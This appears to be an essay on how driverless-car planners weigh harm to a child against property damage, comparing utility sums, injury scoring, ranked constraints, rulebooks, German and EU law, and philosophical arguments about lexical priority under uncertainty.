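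The reply is weaker once a particular child is in front of the car. The risk is now 2%, or 200 times the one in 10,000 in Trottenberg and Rivkin's example. They warn against using a constant value for much larger risks, because what people will pay cannot keep rising in proportion once it takes up a large part of their income. Few parents could find 200,000 euros to remove a 2% risk to their child, and probably even fewer would accept that amount to let a car impose it. For a tiny risk, it may not matter much whether the calculation uses the amount parents would pay or the amount they would accept, but for a 2% risk it matters a great deal. The choice between them depends on whether the child has a right not to be hit, a question the calculation was supposed to avoid.

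A defender can answer that the real decision comes earlier, when engineers write the software. At that point nobody knows which child will run out, and the risk to any given child is minute, so the figure is again being applied to the small risks it suits. I think this justifies the calculation but doesn't make the result fair, since the owners of expensive objects get most of the benefit and pedestrians bear the risk.

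The Coast Guard's own advice suggests giving the sum a smaller role. It reminds its economists that such figures should not be the sole basis for calling a regulation justified, but a planner that always picks the lowest total relies on them alone.

### A planner that scores injuries

Pickering and Burnham designed a planner that compares injuries without converting them into money. In their simulations, a car with up to two occupants heads for a rigid barrier about 10 m away and can instead steer into a path with up to four pedestrians. The car brakes at 5 m/s² from 12, 16 or 20 m/s.

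The planner estimates a pedestrian's injury from impact speed alone, ignoring age, and an occupant's injury from how far the front of the car crumples. It has to calculate this depth quickly, so Pickering and Burnham treated the car as a mass on a spring, with a stiffness fitted to a detailed crash simulation of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. The greatest crumple depth is v√(m/k) for a car of mass m, speed v and stiffness k. At 17.3 m/s with two people aboard, the depth is 0.69 m, beyond the 0.59 m at which damage starts to reach the cabin.

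The planner then places both measures on a severity scale from 1 to 5. Grade n has a weight of (n!)², so the five grades have weights of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400, and the planner interpolates between them. It multiplies the result by the number of people and takes the path with the lower total. The steep scale is meant to make the car avoid causing the worst injuries, but Pickering and Burnham did not derive it from injury data. One person at grade 4 counts as much as 16 people at grade 3, and one person at grade 5 counts as much as 400 people at grade 3. FMCSA, by comparison, counts a critical injury as less than six times as bad as a serious one, which is two grades lower on its scale.

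In the main example, a car with two occupants slows from 20 m/s to 17.3 m/s before impact. Pickering and Burnham give a cost of 476 for hitting two pedestrians and 390 for hitting the barrier, so the car hits the barrier. The 390 appears to be a mistake. The crumple depth is 70.5% of the way from grade 3 to grade 4, so the cost should be 2 × (0.705 × 576 + 0.295 × 36), or about 830. Swapping the two weights produces the published figure. With the corrected cost, the planner would steer into the two pedestrians, or even into three at a cost of 715, to spare the two people in the car.

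The scale also gives a strange result at low speed. A car that starts at 12 m/s has slowed to about 24 km/h when it reaches either target. With two occupants, the planner steers into a lone pedestrian because it totals the harm at 0.95 for the pedestrian and 1.81 for the barrier. Yet hitting the barrier would crumple only about 26 cm of the car's front, well short of the cabin, while a third of the pedestrians hit at such speeds in the British records were severely injured. The planner grades each person's injuries near 1 in both cases. Adding up harms works only if equal numbers stand for equal harms, and here they don't.

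Pickering and Burnham compared this utilitarian planner with a "deontological" one they attribute to Kant. For each number of occupants, they added up the costs over 15 combinations of speed and number of pedestrians.

| | One occupant | Two occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian planner | 1,096 | 1,531 |
| "Kantian" planner | 1,406 | 2,150 |

The utilitarian planner was almost certain to do better, because the totals measure what it minimises. The rival also represents rule-based ethics poorly, because its only rule is never to change course. It drives its occupants into the barrier even when the other path is empty. In the published figures, those cases account for about 90% of its extra cost with one occupant and 70% with two. Correcting the mistake at 20 m/s lowers the shares to about 76% and 44%.

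No serious rule-based theory requires a car to hit a wall when there is an empty lane beside it. A duty not to injure people would require it to steer. Thomson's argument about the trolley driver suggests that staying on course has no special moral standing. Pickering and Burnham themselves note that a car following the same rule could injure or kill people if it started in the pedestrians' lane. In the running case, their "Kantian" car would brake in a straight line and hit the child rather than the dustbins. The comparison is not evidence against planners that put hard constraints on what a car may do to people.

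### Robots that simulate the consequences

A robot can also estimate consequences by simulating them. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested this with small wheeled robots in a 2.2 by 1.8 m arena with a virtual hole. One robot knew where the hole was, while another, standing in for a human, drove straight towards it unaware. Every half second, a linked laptop simulated about 30 possible moves by the first robot, each up to 10 s ahead.

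Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with four moves. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to "human" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ahead and right, into the "human" | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The collision that keeps the "human" out of the hole has the lowest sum. Winfield and colleagues proposed a slightly different rule, in which the robot picks the action least dangerous to the human and considers its own safety only if the human is equally safe either way. Both rules choose the collision here, but they would choose differently if a collision scored 6 for each party. The sum would then be 12, and a robot that minimised the sum would let the human fall.

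Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the robots in the arena used a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that danger to a human dominated. They then built a prototype that puts humans first by an explicit order of priority, which took less than a week. Winfield later remarked in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that working out how to build a robot that follows duties is much harder than working out how to build one that weighs consequences. That may be true of duties in general, even though this priority order was quick to build.

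When one "human" was in danger, the robot headed it off in every run. Winfield and colleagues then sent two towards the hole at about the same time. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that the robot saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In the failures, it often had time to save one, but it set off towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither. It recalculated every half second, and nothing in its scoring favoured either "human" or made it stick to a choice. The successes depended on small chance differences in timing that made one danger appear first. Winfield had deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly because he thought ethicists should decide on one.

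The robots had an easier task than a car, since an overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position and they already had the hole's location. But a car's planner could dither too. It is unlikely to switch back and forth between a child and some dustbins when the totals differ by a factor of 100. It could do so if the object's value were close to the break-even point, or if its label for the shape kept changing, as the Uber car's did in Tempe. In the running case, the car has only 0.1 s to spare, so switching once could leave it too little time to swerve. The obvious remedy is to make the planner keep its choice unless another becomes better by a clear margin.

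### The helmeted motorcyclist

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, raised a different objection. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises expected harm will hit that rider, the more careful of the two. An essay in Zócalo Public Square cites an official estimate that helmets reduce deaths by 22% to 42%. If the bareheaded rider has a 50% risk of death and a helmet cuts it by 30%, the helmeted rider's risk is 35%. The expected harm is then 5 million euros for hitting the bareheaded rider and 3.5 million for hitting the helmeted one.

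One reply is that the sum leaves out how people would respond to the cars' choices. The Zócalo essayist, a motorcyclist, says he might stop wearing a helmet if he knew that cars would aim for it. Each time a car chooses to hit a helmeted rider, it saves 0.15 expected deaths. Suppose 1,000 helmeted riders die every year in some country. Without helmets, about 1,430 of the same riders would have died, so if 1% of riders gave up their helmets, roughly four more would die each year, canceling the benefit of about 28 of these choices. Robohub describes a similar effect on car buyers, who might face higher insurance premiums for safer cars if driverless cars preferred to hit those cars.

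The reply shows that a utilitarian need not steer towards the helmeted rider, but it explains less well why doing so is wrong. If manufacturers kept the policy secret, riders would not react and the utilitarian calculation would again favour hitting the helmeted rider, who would have just as strong a complaint. In practice, a car also cannot forecast helmet sales in a fraction of a second, so its designers would have to estimate the effect in advance and add a fixed correction.

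Geisslinger and colleagues include a correction of this kind. Their planner gives less weight to a road user's risk if that person is responsible for creating it, partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop. It is unknown whether this would discourage anyone. Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios but left the correction out because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

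The correction could also count against a child. A child who runs into the road may well be breaking a traffic rule, and because the planner ignores age, it would discount the child's risk as it would a reckless adult's. If the sum included property, a 50% discount would halve the death-only break-even point to 100,000 euros. A four-year-old doesn't know how the car is programmed, so the discount could not make the child more careful, and at most it might influence the parents.

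## Weighing by rule

A planner that adds up harms will hit the child if avoiding the child would cause enough property damage. Designers who find this unacceptable for any amount of damage can use a rule-based approach, in which the machine chooses only among actions that fixed rules permit, regardless of the total harm. They then have to express "never hit a person to save property" in a form the planner can compute, and decide what it should do when every path breaks a rule.

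### How a rule enters a planner

Planners commonly compare paths with a *cost function*, a formula that gives each path a single number to be made as small as possible. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start with one that deals only with steering:

J = C₁ × Σ e(i)² + C₂ × Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. The weights C₁ and C₂ reflect how much the designer cares about staying on the path and about turning the wheel gently. A higher C₂ gives a smoother ride that strays further from the path. Gerdes and Thornton liken this trade-off to consequentialism, because a gain on one goal can always make up for a loss on another.

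With this formula alone, the car in the running case would drive straight into the child, because going straight carries no penalty. The designer could add a penalty for hitting people, but Gerdes and Thornton prefer a *hard constraint*, a limit that no gain on another goal can justify crossing. They liken this to deontology. The planner discards every path that hits a pedestrian, a vehicle or any other object, then looks for the remaining path with the lowest penalty. The car therefore takes a collision-free path if it can find one, however uncomfortable the steering.

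When a collision is unavoidable, the planner discards every path and the problem has no solution. This is the mathematical form of the familiar objection that rules conflict. Engineers usually solve it with a *soft constraint*, a limit that the planner may cross for a very large penalty when no path respects every limit. The designer can rank the limits by giving some larger penalties than others.

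The choice between hard and soft constraints matters in ordinary traffic too. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. With the lane boundaries as hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, blocking the traffic behind it. With soft boundaries, it could go around the obstacle, using the other lane if passing was allowed and nothing was coming, or the shoulder otherwise. Gerdes and Thornton therefore treat traffic laws as soft constraints, roughly as human drivers do, and reserve hard constraints for avoiding collisions. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested such design choices on a real car, on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. In the running case, a painted line between the car and the dustbins should not stop the car from swerving.

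### Three rules about collisions

Gerdes and Thornton rewrote Asimov's laws to rank what an automated vehicle should avoid hitting. Under their rules, the vehicle should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless that is the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit any other object unless that is the only way to follow the first two rules.

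In the running case, suppose there are five dustbins in the row and the planner adds a penalty of 1,000,000 for each pedestrian or cyclist hit, 10,000 for each vehicle and 100 for each other object. These weights are invented, and the example leaves out the small penalties for steering.

| Path | What the car hits | Value of the property (euros) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight ahead | One child | None | 1,000,000 |
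| Swerve | Five dustbins | 2,000 | 500 |
| Swerve, with the museum piece in place of the dustbins | One object | 2,000,000 | 100 |

The car swerves in both versions, and the price of the museum piece no longer matters because the planner never uses it. Price should matter when no child is at risk, but given a choice between the dustbins and the museum piece, this planner would destroy the museum piece, since that is one object instead of five. A designer could fix that by letting price break ties between objects, at the bottom of the ranking.

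Gerdes and Thornton rank collisions rather than injuries because injuries are hard for a car to predict. Asimov's First Law assumes that a robot understands harm and can work out which actions lead to it. A planner that minimises injury must do the same, and Gerdes and Thornton doubt that detailed injury forecasts are useful when the car is not even sure what the objects are. The risk of death at 22 km/h is uncertain by a factor of about ten, which supports their doubt. Their rules need only a rough category for each object, which they thought the sensors of 2016 could already supply.

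Ranking collisions also narrows what the car must do. It must not start a collision, but it does not have to prevent harm in general, so nobody has to program it to enter an accident it would otherwise have avoided. This rules out some rescues. One move that Winfield and colleagues scored for their small wheeled robot was a gentle collision with the "human" to keep it out of the hole. A robot forbidden to hit pedestrians would have to let the "human" fall.

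### The price of the ranking

Gerdes and Thornton admit that the ranking will sometimes give a worse result than a utilitarian calculation, because a minor injury to a pedestrian might cost society less than serious damage to property. Suppose the child in the running case appears 14.8 m ahead instead of 12.8 m. The car now has 12 m to brake, so v² = 196 − 2 × 8 × 12 = 4, and it reaches the child at 2 m/s (7 km/h). That impact may well cause only bruises, which FMCSA's scale would value at 30,000 euros, but under the ranking the car still hits the museum piece at 14 m/s.

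They reply that such collisions should be very rare, and that society might accept an occasional poor result in return for cars that clearly put human life first. A better reply is that the car cannot know the injury will be slight. Paez-Granados and Billard's tests with a child dummy showed that a mild blow can still lead to a dangerous fall, so a planner that spared the museum piece because it expected only bruises would sometimes be badly wrong. This argument supports the ranking for cars, which are heavy and usually fast. It is much less convincing for a cleaning robot that might brush against someone's sleeve at walking pace, where a designer would probably want to exempt harmless contact.

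The ranking is also incomplete. None of the three rules covers the occupants, so a concrete wall is just another object. The rules don't account for speed either, so the car would hit a van at 14 m/s to avoid touching a cyclist at 2 m/s. Gerdes and Thornton call their examples "far from complete" and say that a reasonable set of costs and constraints will take further work.

### Why a huge weight is not a constraint

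Giving human life an enormous value in the utility-based approach raises the break-even point but does not remove it. If a death counts as 10 billion euros instead of 10 million, the death-only break-even point in the running case rises from 200,000 to 200 million euros.

The larger weight also distorts ordinary driving. A one-in-a-million risk of killing somebody on the pavement now counts as 10,000 euros, enough to outweigh almost any consideration of comfort, progress or wear on the car. The planner would brake or swerve to reduce risks that no sensible driver would notice. Gerdes and Thornton warn that when one cost is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, the optimization problem can become "poorly conditioned". Tiny changes in the input then produce large changes in the answer, and the car may steer erratically or take extreme actions. They compare this with Pascal's wager, in which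 an enormous penalty for being wrong outweighs every other reason. A hard constraint doesn't distort the choice among paths that satisfy it, because the planner compares those paths only by their ordinary costs.

Hard constraints work when a collision-free path exists. In an unavoidable collision, Gerdes and Thornton's planner falls back on soft constraints, so the ranking of people over objects depends on large weights, which is awkward for a rule-based approach. They acknowledge this and call the result a hybrid. With the invented weights above, 10,001 objects would outweigh one pedestrian. No car can hit that many at once, so the weights behave like a strict ranking in practice. But leaving its price out of the sum is what keeps the museum piece from outweighing the child. If somebody later added repair bills to the penalty for hitting objects, a sufficiently expensive object would outweigh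 the child again.

### Rulebooks

A planner can avoid weights by comparing paths one rule at a time. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues used such a system at nuTonomy, a developer of driverless cars, and describe it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and higher the worse it breaks the rule. A speed limit, for example, might count the seconds the car spends above 45 km/h. Censi and colleagues put the rules in order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which x does better. This ordering never rules out an outcome, so the planner can still choose the least bad one when every option is terrible.

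If the rules form a single ranked list, they follow *lexical priority*, which means any difference on the first value outweighs all differences on the values below it. The planner uses lower rules only to break ties.

For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies. In the running case, if the car brakes, it hits the 15 kg child and accelerates the child to about 5.9 m/s, transferring ½ × 15 × 5.9², or roughly 260 joules. Swerving transfers none, so the car swerves without considering any lower-ranked rule about property.

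Absorbed energy is a poor measure for choosing between people. A 75 kg adult hit at the same speed as the child would absorb about 1,220 joules. The child would absorb less, but only because a child is lighter, so a planner that had to hit one of them would pick the child. Censi and colleagues offer the measure as a way of making the car slow down before it hits someone, and it works well for that.

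An experiment by Censi and colleagues on unavoidable collisions shows how much the order of the rules matters. They set up the planner of a test car, a Renault Zoe travelling at 9.5 m/s, to register two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, moving slowly towards it. One was in the car's own lane, on the wrong side of the road, and the other was in the opposite lane. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², which was too little to avoid a collision. With a single rule against collisions, scored by impact speed, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room for braking. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by somebody else. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side.

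The same ordering could be disastrous in the running example. If a child runs into the road, a court might well find that the car was not at fault for hitting the child, whereas it would plainly be at fault for driving into a row of dustbins. Under a rulebook that puts liability first, the car would then hit the child rather than the dustbins. Censi and colleagues avoid this by putting human safety above everything else, which they regard as the only priority not open to discussion.

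Rulebooks also partly answer the objection that rules are incomplete. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rules as minor as not scaring farm animals. They proved that a designer can add a rule at the bottom of the list, or settle the order of two unranked rules, without reversing any preference the rulebook already contained. A government could therefore fix "people before property" at the top and leave manufacturers to fill in the rest. The proof doesn't cover a rule inserted higher up. If engineers discover that they left out a rule about prams, it belongs near the top, and they will have to recheck everything below it.

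Lexical priority also has a drawback, because property almost never affects the decision. Property counts only when the risks to people are tied, and ties are rare when risk is measured on a continuous scale. This is tolerable when one path hits a child and the other hits nobody, but less so when every path carries some tiny risk to someone.

### Proving what the machine will choose

Engineers can sometimes prove that a machine will follow a ranking, which gives rankings a practical advantage over a sum with many weights. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues did this for software that makes decisions for unmanned aircraft, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). The software stores beliefs about its surroundings, a set of plans, and an ethical policy that ranks the principles a plan might violate. When every available plan violates a principle, the software chooses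 the one whose violations are least serious. A program called a model checker works through the possible combinations of beliefs and confirms that the software picks the best plan in each.

Suppose a drone with a failed engine can come down on a busy footpath, in a field of cows or on an empty greenhouse, and its policy ranks people above animals and animals above property. It should choose the greenhouse, and a model checker can prove that it always will if its beliefs are correct. But if the camera fails to detect the people, the drone believes the footpath is empty and lands there. The proof still holds because it covers only the step from the drone's beliefs to its choice.

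Gerdes and Thornton's ranking is just as vulnerable to a wrong label. Suppose the detector mistakes the child in the running case for a bollard. Braking straight ahead now carries a penalty of 100 for hitting one object, while swerving carries a penalty of 500 for hitting five. The car therefore hits the child, as its rules require. Even good detectors often miss children. A planner that adds up expected harm can at least respond to a small probability that the supposed bollard is a child, but a ranking of classes cannot use that probability once the software has settled on a label.

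Gerdes and Thornton accept that the car will sometimes misclassify objects, but their ranking needs only broad categories, and the most common mistakes with children may not affect those. For example, a detector that mistakes a child for an adult has still found a pedestrian, and the ranking treats the two alike. Designers can also decide in advance how to classify a doubtful shape. If prams and unidentified upright shapes rank with pedestrians, the car swerves in the example above, though it will also hit some dustbins to avoid a parcel. Designers must still decide how much doubt is enough to rank a shape with pedestrians.

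### People and property in German law

Germany was the first country to write such a ranking into a law on driverless cars. In 2016 its transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry executives and a bishop. Rule 7 of the commission's 2017 report states that in unavoidable hazardous situations "the protection of human life enjoys top priority". It requires developers, as far as the technology allows, to program the system to accept damage to animals or property if that prevents personal injury.

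The opening statement of Rule 7 concerns life, but its instruction to programmers covers any personal injury, however slight. So the commission, like Gerdes and Thornton, accepted that the car should hit the museum piece to spare the child a bruise. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, thinks it will be hard to find anyone who disagrees with Rule 7. A consistent utilitarian would disagree in the case of the bruise, though probably in few others.

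In July 2021 the Autonomous Driving Act turned part of the report into law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When harm to one legally protected interest or another, such as life, health or property, is unavoidable, the system must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. When the unavoidable choice is between human lives, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics, which include age according to the commission's list. This restriction does not apply to a choice between a child and dustbins.

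In the plain version of the running case, the Act and the commission's rule lead to the same result, but they differ when the injury is minor. The Act puts life first but does not rank health against property. It requires only that the system take their importance into account. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the Act lets a car risk bruising somebody to avoid destroying something very valuable, which Rule 7 would not allow.

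The Act's treatment of risk is also somewhat unclear. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) reproduces the German text, in which the clause that ranks legal interests refers to harm (*Schädigung*) and the clause on personal characteristics refers to endangering life (*Gefährdung*). An impact with a 2% chance of killing a child endangers a life but will probably not end it. The priority for life should still apply despite the literal wording, since hardly any traffic accident is certain to kill. However, the Act gives no figure for how large a risk to life must be to outrank a given loss of property.

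One of Kirchmair's criticisms is similar. He argues that a law on driverless cars has to contain numbers, because a machine needs far more precise instructions than the general rules people can follow. A duty to avoid and reduce harm can lead to many outcomes, and the Act leaves manufacturers to choose among them.

His main complaint is about choices between people, where the Act does not settle whether a car may steer towards a smaller group to spare a larger one. Kirchmair holds that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, and that they may not leave such decisions to companies. The commission had held back because it considered genuine dilemmas too dependent on the particular situation to be standardised. Kirchmair replies that the cars will do something in any case, so if the law doesn't decide, the manufacturer will. He seems right, and the same applies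 to the child and the object. If the law sets no threshold for an uncertain shape or a slight injury, an engineer will have to set one.

Kriebitz and colleagues ask whether a car may take into account that somebody is breaking a traffic rule, which is unclear because the Act does not define personal characteristics. If it may, a planner could lawfully give less weight to the risk to a child who has run into the road, as Geisslinger and colleagues' responsibility correction would. This could matter a great deal if the alternative were hitting another person, but it would matter little if the alternative were hitting dustbins, because the Act puts life above property whoever is at fault.

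### European and international rules

The European Union takes a similar approach in its rules for approving fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the driving system to give the highest priority to protecting human life. In an emergency, the system must avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise safety risks to occupants and other road users, taking account of how vulnerable those road users are. It may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or give the people inside the vehicle priority over those outside.

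The regulation's definition of an emergency mentions damage to property alongside harm to health, but its requirements don't include reducing that damage. In the running case, the regulation clearly supports swerving, since hitting the dustbins endangers nobody. Like the German Act, it gives no figure for handling a shape the robot can't identify with certainty. It goes further than the Act on injury, because its duty to minimise risks to safety isn't limited to risks of death.

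An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), kept these requirements and added stricter ones for cars that park themselves. Such a car may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. This is a legal hard constraint, with no fallback if the car cannot meet it. With the brakes and reaction time of the running case, a car at 30 km/h needs 6 m to stop, so it would hit a child who stepped out 3 m ahead. But the manufacturer must also set a maximum speed that suits the car park, and at about 20 km/h the car could stop in time. The ban on all collisions therefore makes more sense as a limit on speed than as an instruction for the last second before a crash.

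The United Nations rules are vaguer about what a car should protect. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already applies in the EU. WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features* quotes its requirement that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". This requirement gives no guidance once a collision is unavoidable.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. One is a global technical regulation, which each country can choose whether to adopt into its own law. The other is a draft UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object to the draft, so the regulation cannot take effect before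 the end of January 2027.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft of the global technical regulation, quotes two requirements. The system must not cause a collision, and when it cannot avoid one it must "aim to mitigate its severity". Neither ranks people above property, and "severity" could mean several things. A 1,500 kg car has about 147,000 joules of kinetic energy if it hits the dustbins at 14 m/s and 27,000 if it hits the child at 6 m/s, so a planner that measured severity by impact energy would hit the child. Surely no regulator intends that, but the draft contains no numerical performance requirements. Instead, manufacturers must make a structured argument, known as a safety case, that their system is free from unreasonable risk, and they would have to explain in it how the car measures severity.

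## Acting on a small chance that the obstacle is a child

A ranking of people above property can guide a car only once the software has identified the obstacle. Suppose that in the running case the software hasn't identified the metre-tall shape, which may be a child or a bin, and gives a probability p that it is a child. The car can still either brake and hit the shape or swerve into the dustbins.

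### The threshold for swerving

For a planner that minimises expected harm, braking costs p × 0.02 × 10,000,000 = p × 200,000 euros and swerving costs 2,000. The car should therefore swerve when p is above 2,000 / 200,000, or 1%. In general, the threshold is

p* = D / (r × V)

where D is the damage from swerving, r is the risk that the impact would kill a child, and V is the value of a life. The formula ignores the damage to the shape if it turns out to be a bin. Counting 400 euros for that, a fifth of the cost of a row of five, would lower the threshold to 0.8%.

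The table shows how the threshold changes with the damage and the injury risk. The last column uses the figure of 429,600 euros, which counts every grade of injury.

| Damage from swerving | 0.3% risk of death | 2% risk of death | 3% risk of death | All injuries counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros (dustbins) | 6.7% | 1% | 0.67% | 0.47% |
| 20,000 euros (an empty parked car) | 67% | 10% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
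| 2 million euros (the museum piece) | Never | Never | Never | Never |

For the dustbins, uncertainty about the risk of death is enough by itself to move the threshold by a factor of ten. For the parked car, at the lowest risk of death, the planner would drive into a shape that was more likely than not to be a child, which few people would accept.

It is also hard to get p below a threshold of 1%. Suppose a detector misses 26% of children, like one of the best that Li and colleagues tested, and never mistakes a bin for a person. If it reports no pedestrian, p is below 1% only if the chance of a child was below about 3.7% before the detector ran. Outside a school when pupils are leaving, that initial chance may well be higher, and then the car should swerve even though its detector has found nobody.

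### Why lexical priority leaves no room for doubt

Under lexical priority, property matters only when the risks to people are tied. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, models this by giving each action a pair of expected values and comparing the second values only if the first are equal. In the running case, braking scores ⟨−0.02p, 0⟩ and swerving scores ⟨0, −2,000⟩. Even if p is one in a billion, the first value for braking is below zero, so the car swerves. It would also swerve if the museum piece stood in place of the dustbins.

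The pair at least ranks risks to people sensibly. Treating a child's death as infinitely bad would not, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. In Smith's example, a doctor must give a dying patient one of three drugs, with chances of a fatal reaction of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs are equally bad, whereas the pair ranks the safest drug best.

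But a detector's score is never exactly zero, because the function that usually produces it from the raw output approaches zero without reaching it, as the injury curves do. A planner with strict lexical priority would therefore have to treat every hedge, rubbish bag and parked van as a possible child. It could hardly drive, since setting off nearly always carries more risk to somebody than staying parked.

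Gerdes and Thornton's ranking avoids this only because it gives no weight to any remaining chance of a child once the software has classified the obstacle. It therefore has a cut-off, though perhaps nobody chose it deliberately.

### The argument from risk

Philosophers had discussed the same difficulty before anyone needed to program a robot to handle it. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier means to kill them. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to intentionally kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences, has to say how sure the rescuer must be that the skier is not innocent before shooting.

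Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the argument to every theory with lexical priority. Applied to the car, it runs as follows:

1. If the car were certain to kill a child by staying on course, no amount of property could justify doing so.
2. In practice, the planner knows only that an action has some probability of killing a child.
3. The prohibition must therefore apply at any probability above zero, only at certainty, or above some threshold in between.
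4. If it applies at any probability above zero, it forbids almost everything.
5. If it applies only at certainty, it forbids almost nothing, because almost nothing is certain.
6. If it applies above a threshold, two actions can each be permissible, whether or not the car does the other, and yet be forbidden as a pair.

Philosophers dispute the sixth premise most. Suppose the prohibition applies when the chance of a child is above 1%, and a car meets two unidentified shapes on one journey, each with a 0.9% chance of being a child. The car is allowed to brake into either one but not both, because the chance that at least one is a child is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%. Huemer thinks this breaks a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The principle covers only actions that are each acceptable whether or not one does the other. It doesn't apply to cutting two wires on a bomb if cutting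 either one alone would defuse it but cutting both would set it off.

Huemer's remedy is to drop lexical priority and give every reason a finite weight, multiplied by the probability that it applies. The 1% threshold works this way. A designer can accept this without being a utilitarian, since the child's right not to be hit could carry more weight than the harm alone.

Some absolutists would forbid only intended harm, on the grounds that people usually know their own intentions even when they can't foresee results. This rule would be easier to obey, but it wouldn't protect the child. When the car brakes but still hits an obstacle that might be a child, nobody, including its designers, intends to harm anyone.

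Others would add the risks together, so that braking into the first shape uses up part of a fixed allowance of risk. Huemer replies with the example of a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted threshold. Over millions of trials, the total risk would still exceed the threshold, so the prohibition would require abolishing the court. If each juror had a separate allowance, the standard of proof would depend on which jurors had served before. Similarly, a car that had passed many doubtful shapes that month would have to be more cautious than an identical new car.

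Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* by basing the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. A child can object to the risk the car imposes on that child, but not to the sum of the risks to different children. The two encounters taken together are then no longer forbidden.

Huemer objects that a limit on each person's risk can favour killing many people at random. Suppose the limit is 10%. A soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, even to end a war. But he may let a computer pick at random one of ten cities to destroy, each with a million innocent inhabitants, because no inhabitant's risk is above 10%.

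The individualist defence has another weakness in the running case, where the doubt is about whether anyone is there to object. Nobody has a complaint if the shape is a bin, but if it is a child, that child faces a 2% risk of death, however unlikely the software thought this was to be a child.

A car's designers need a number, but the dispute over absolutism and risk continues. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that absolutism can answer its critics with orthodox expected utility theory. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* uses formal proofs to sort constraint-based theories by how well they can handle risk.

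### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The obvious fix is to keep ranking harm to people above damage to property, but ignore any chance below, say, 1% that the obstacle is a child. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* gives an everyday reason for something like this. Driving to the shops carries a tiny chance of killing someone, and it would be absurd to treat that chance as if the death were certain.

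Under a cut-off, a small error in estimating p can lead to a much worse choice. With the museum piece at stake, the car would destroy it at p = 1.01% and spare it at p = 0.99%, and no detector's scores are that accurate. Small errors matter less near the utility threshold, because the two actions are almost equally bad there.

The result can also depend on how the software divides up the possibilities. Smith imagines a pile of painkillers that contains ten poisoned pills. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each falls below the cut-off and handing a pill to a friend looks harmless, even though the risk is too large to ignore when the ten count as one outcome. Similarly, a car's software might treat a child standing still, a child running left, a child running right and a child on a scooter as separate outcomes, each with a probability of 0.4%. It could dismiss all four, although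 the total chance that the obstacle is a child is 1.6%.

Adding up the probabilities of all the ways the shape could be a child solves that version of the problem. Smith proposes a more radical solution, which is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal rather than improbable. A child beside dustbins on a residential street is normal, so a car could not ignore the possibility, however low the score. Engineers know how to calibrate a probability, but it is much less clear how they would measure abnormality.

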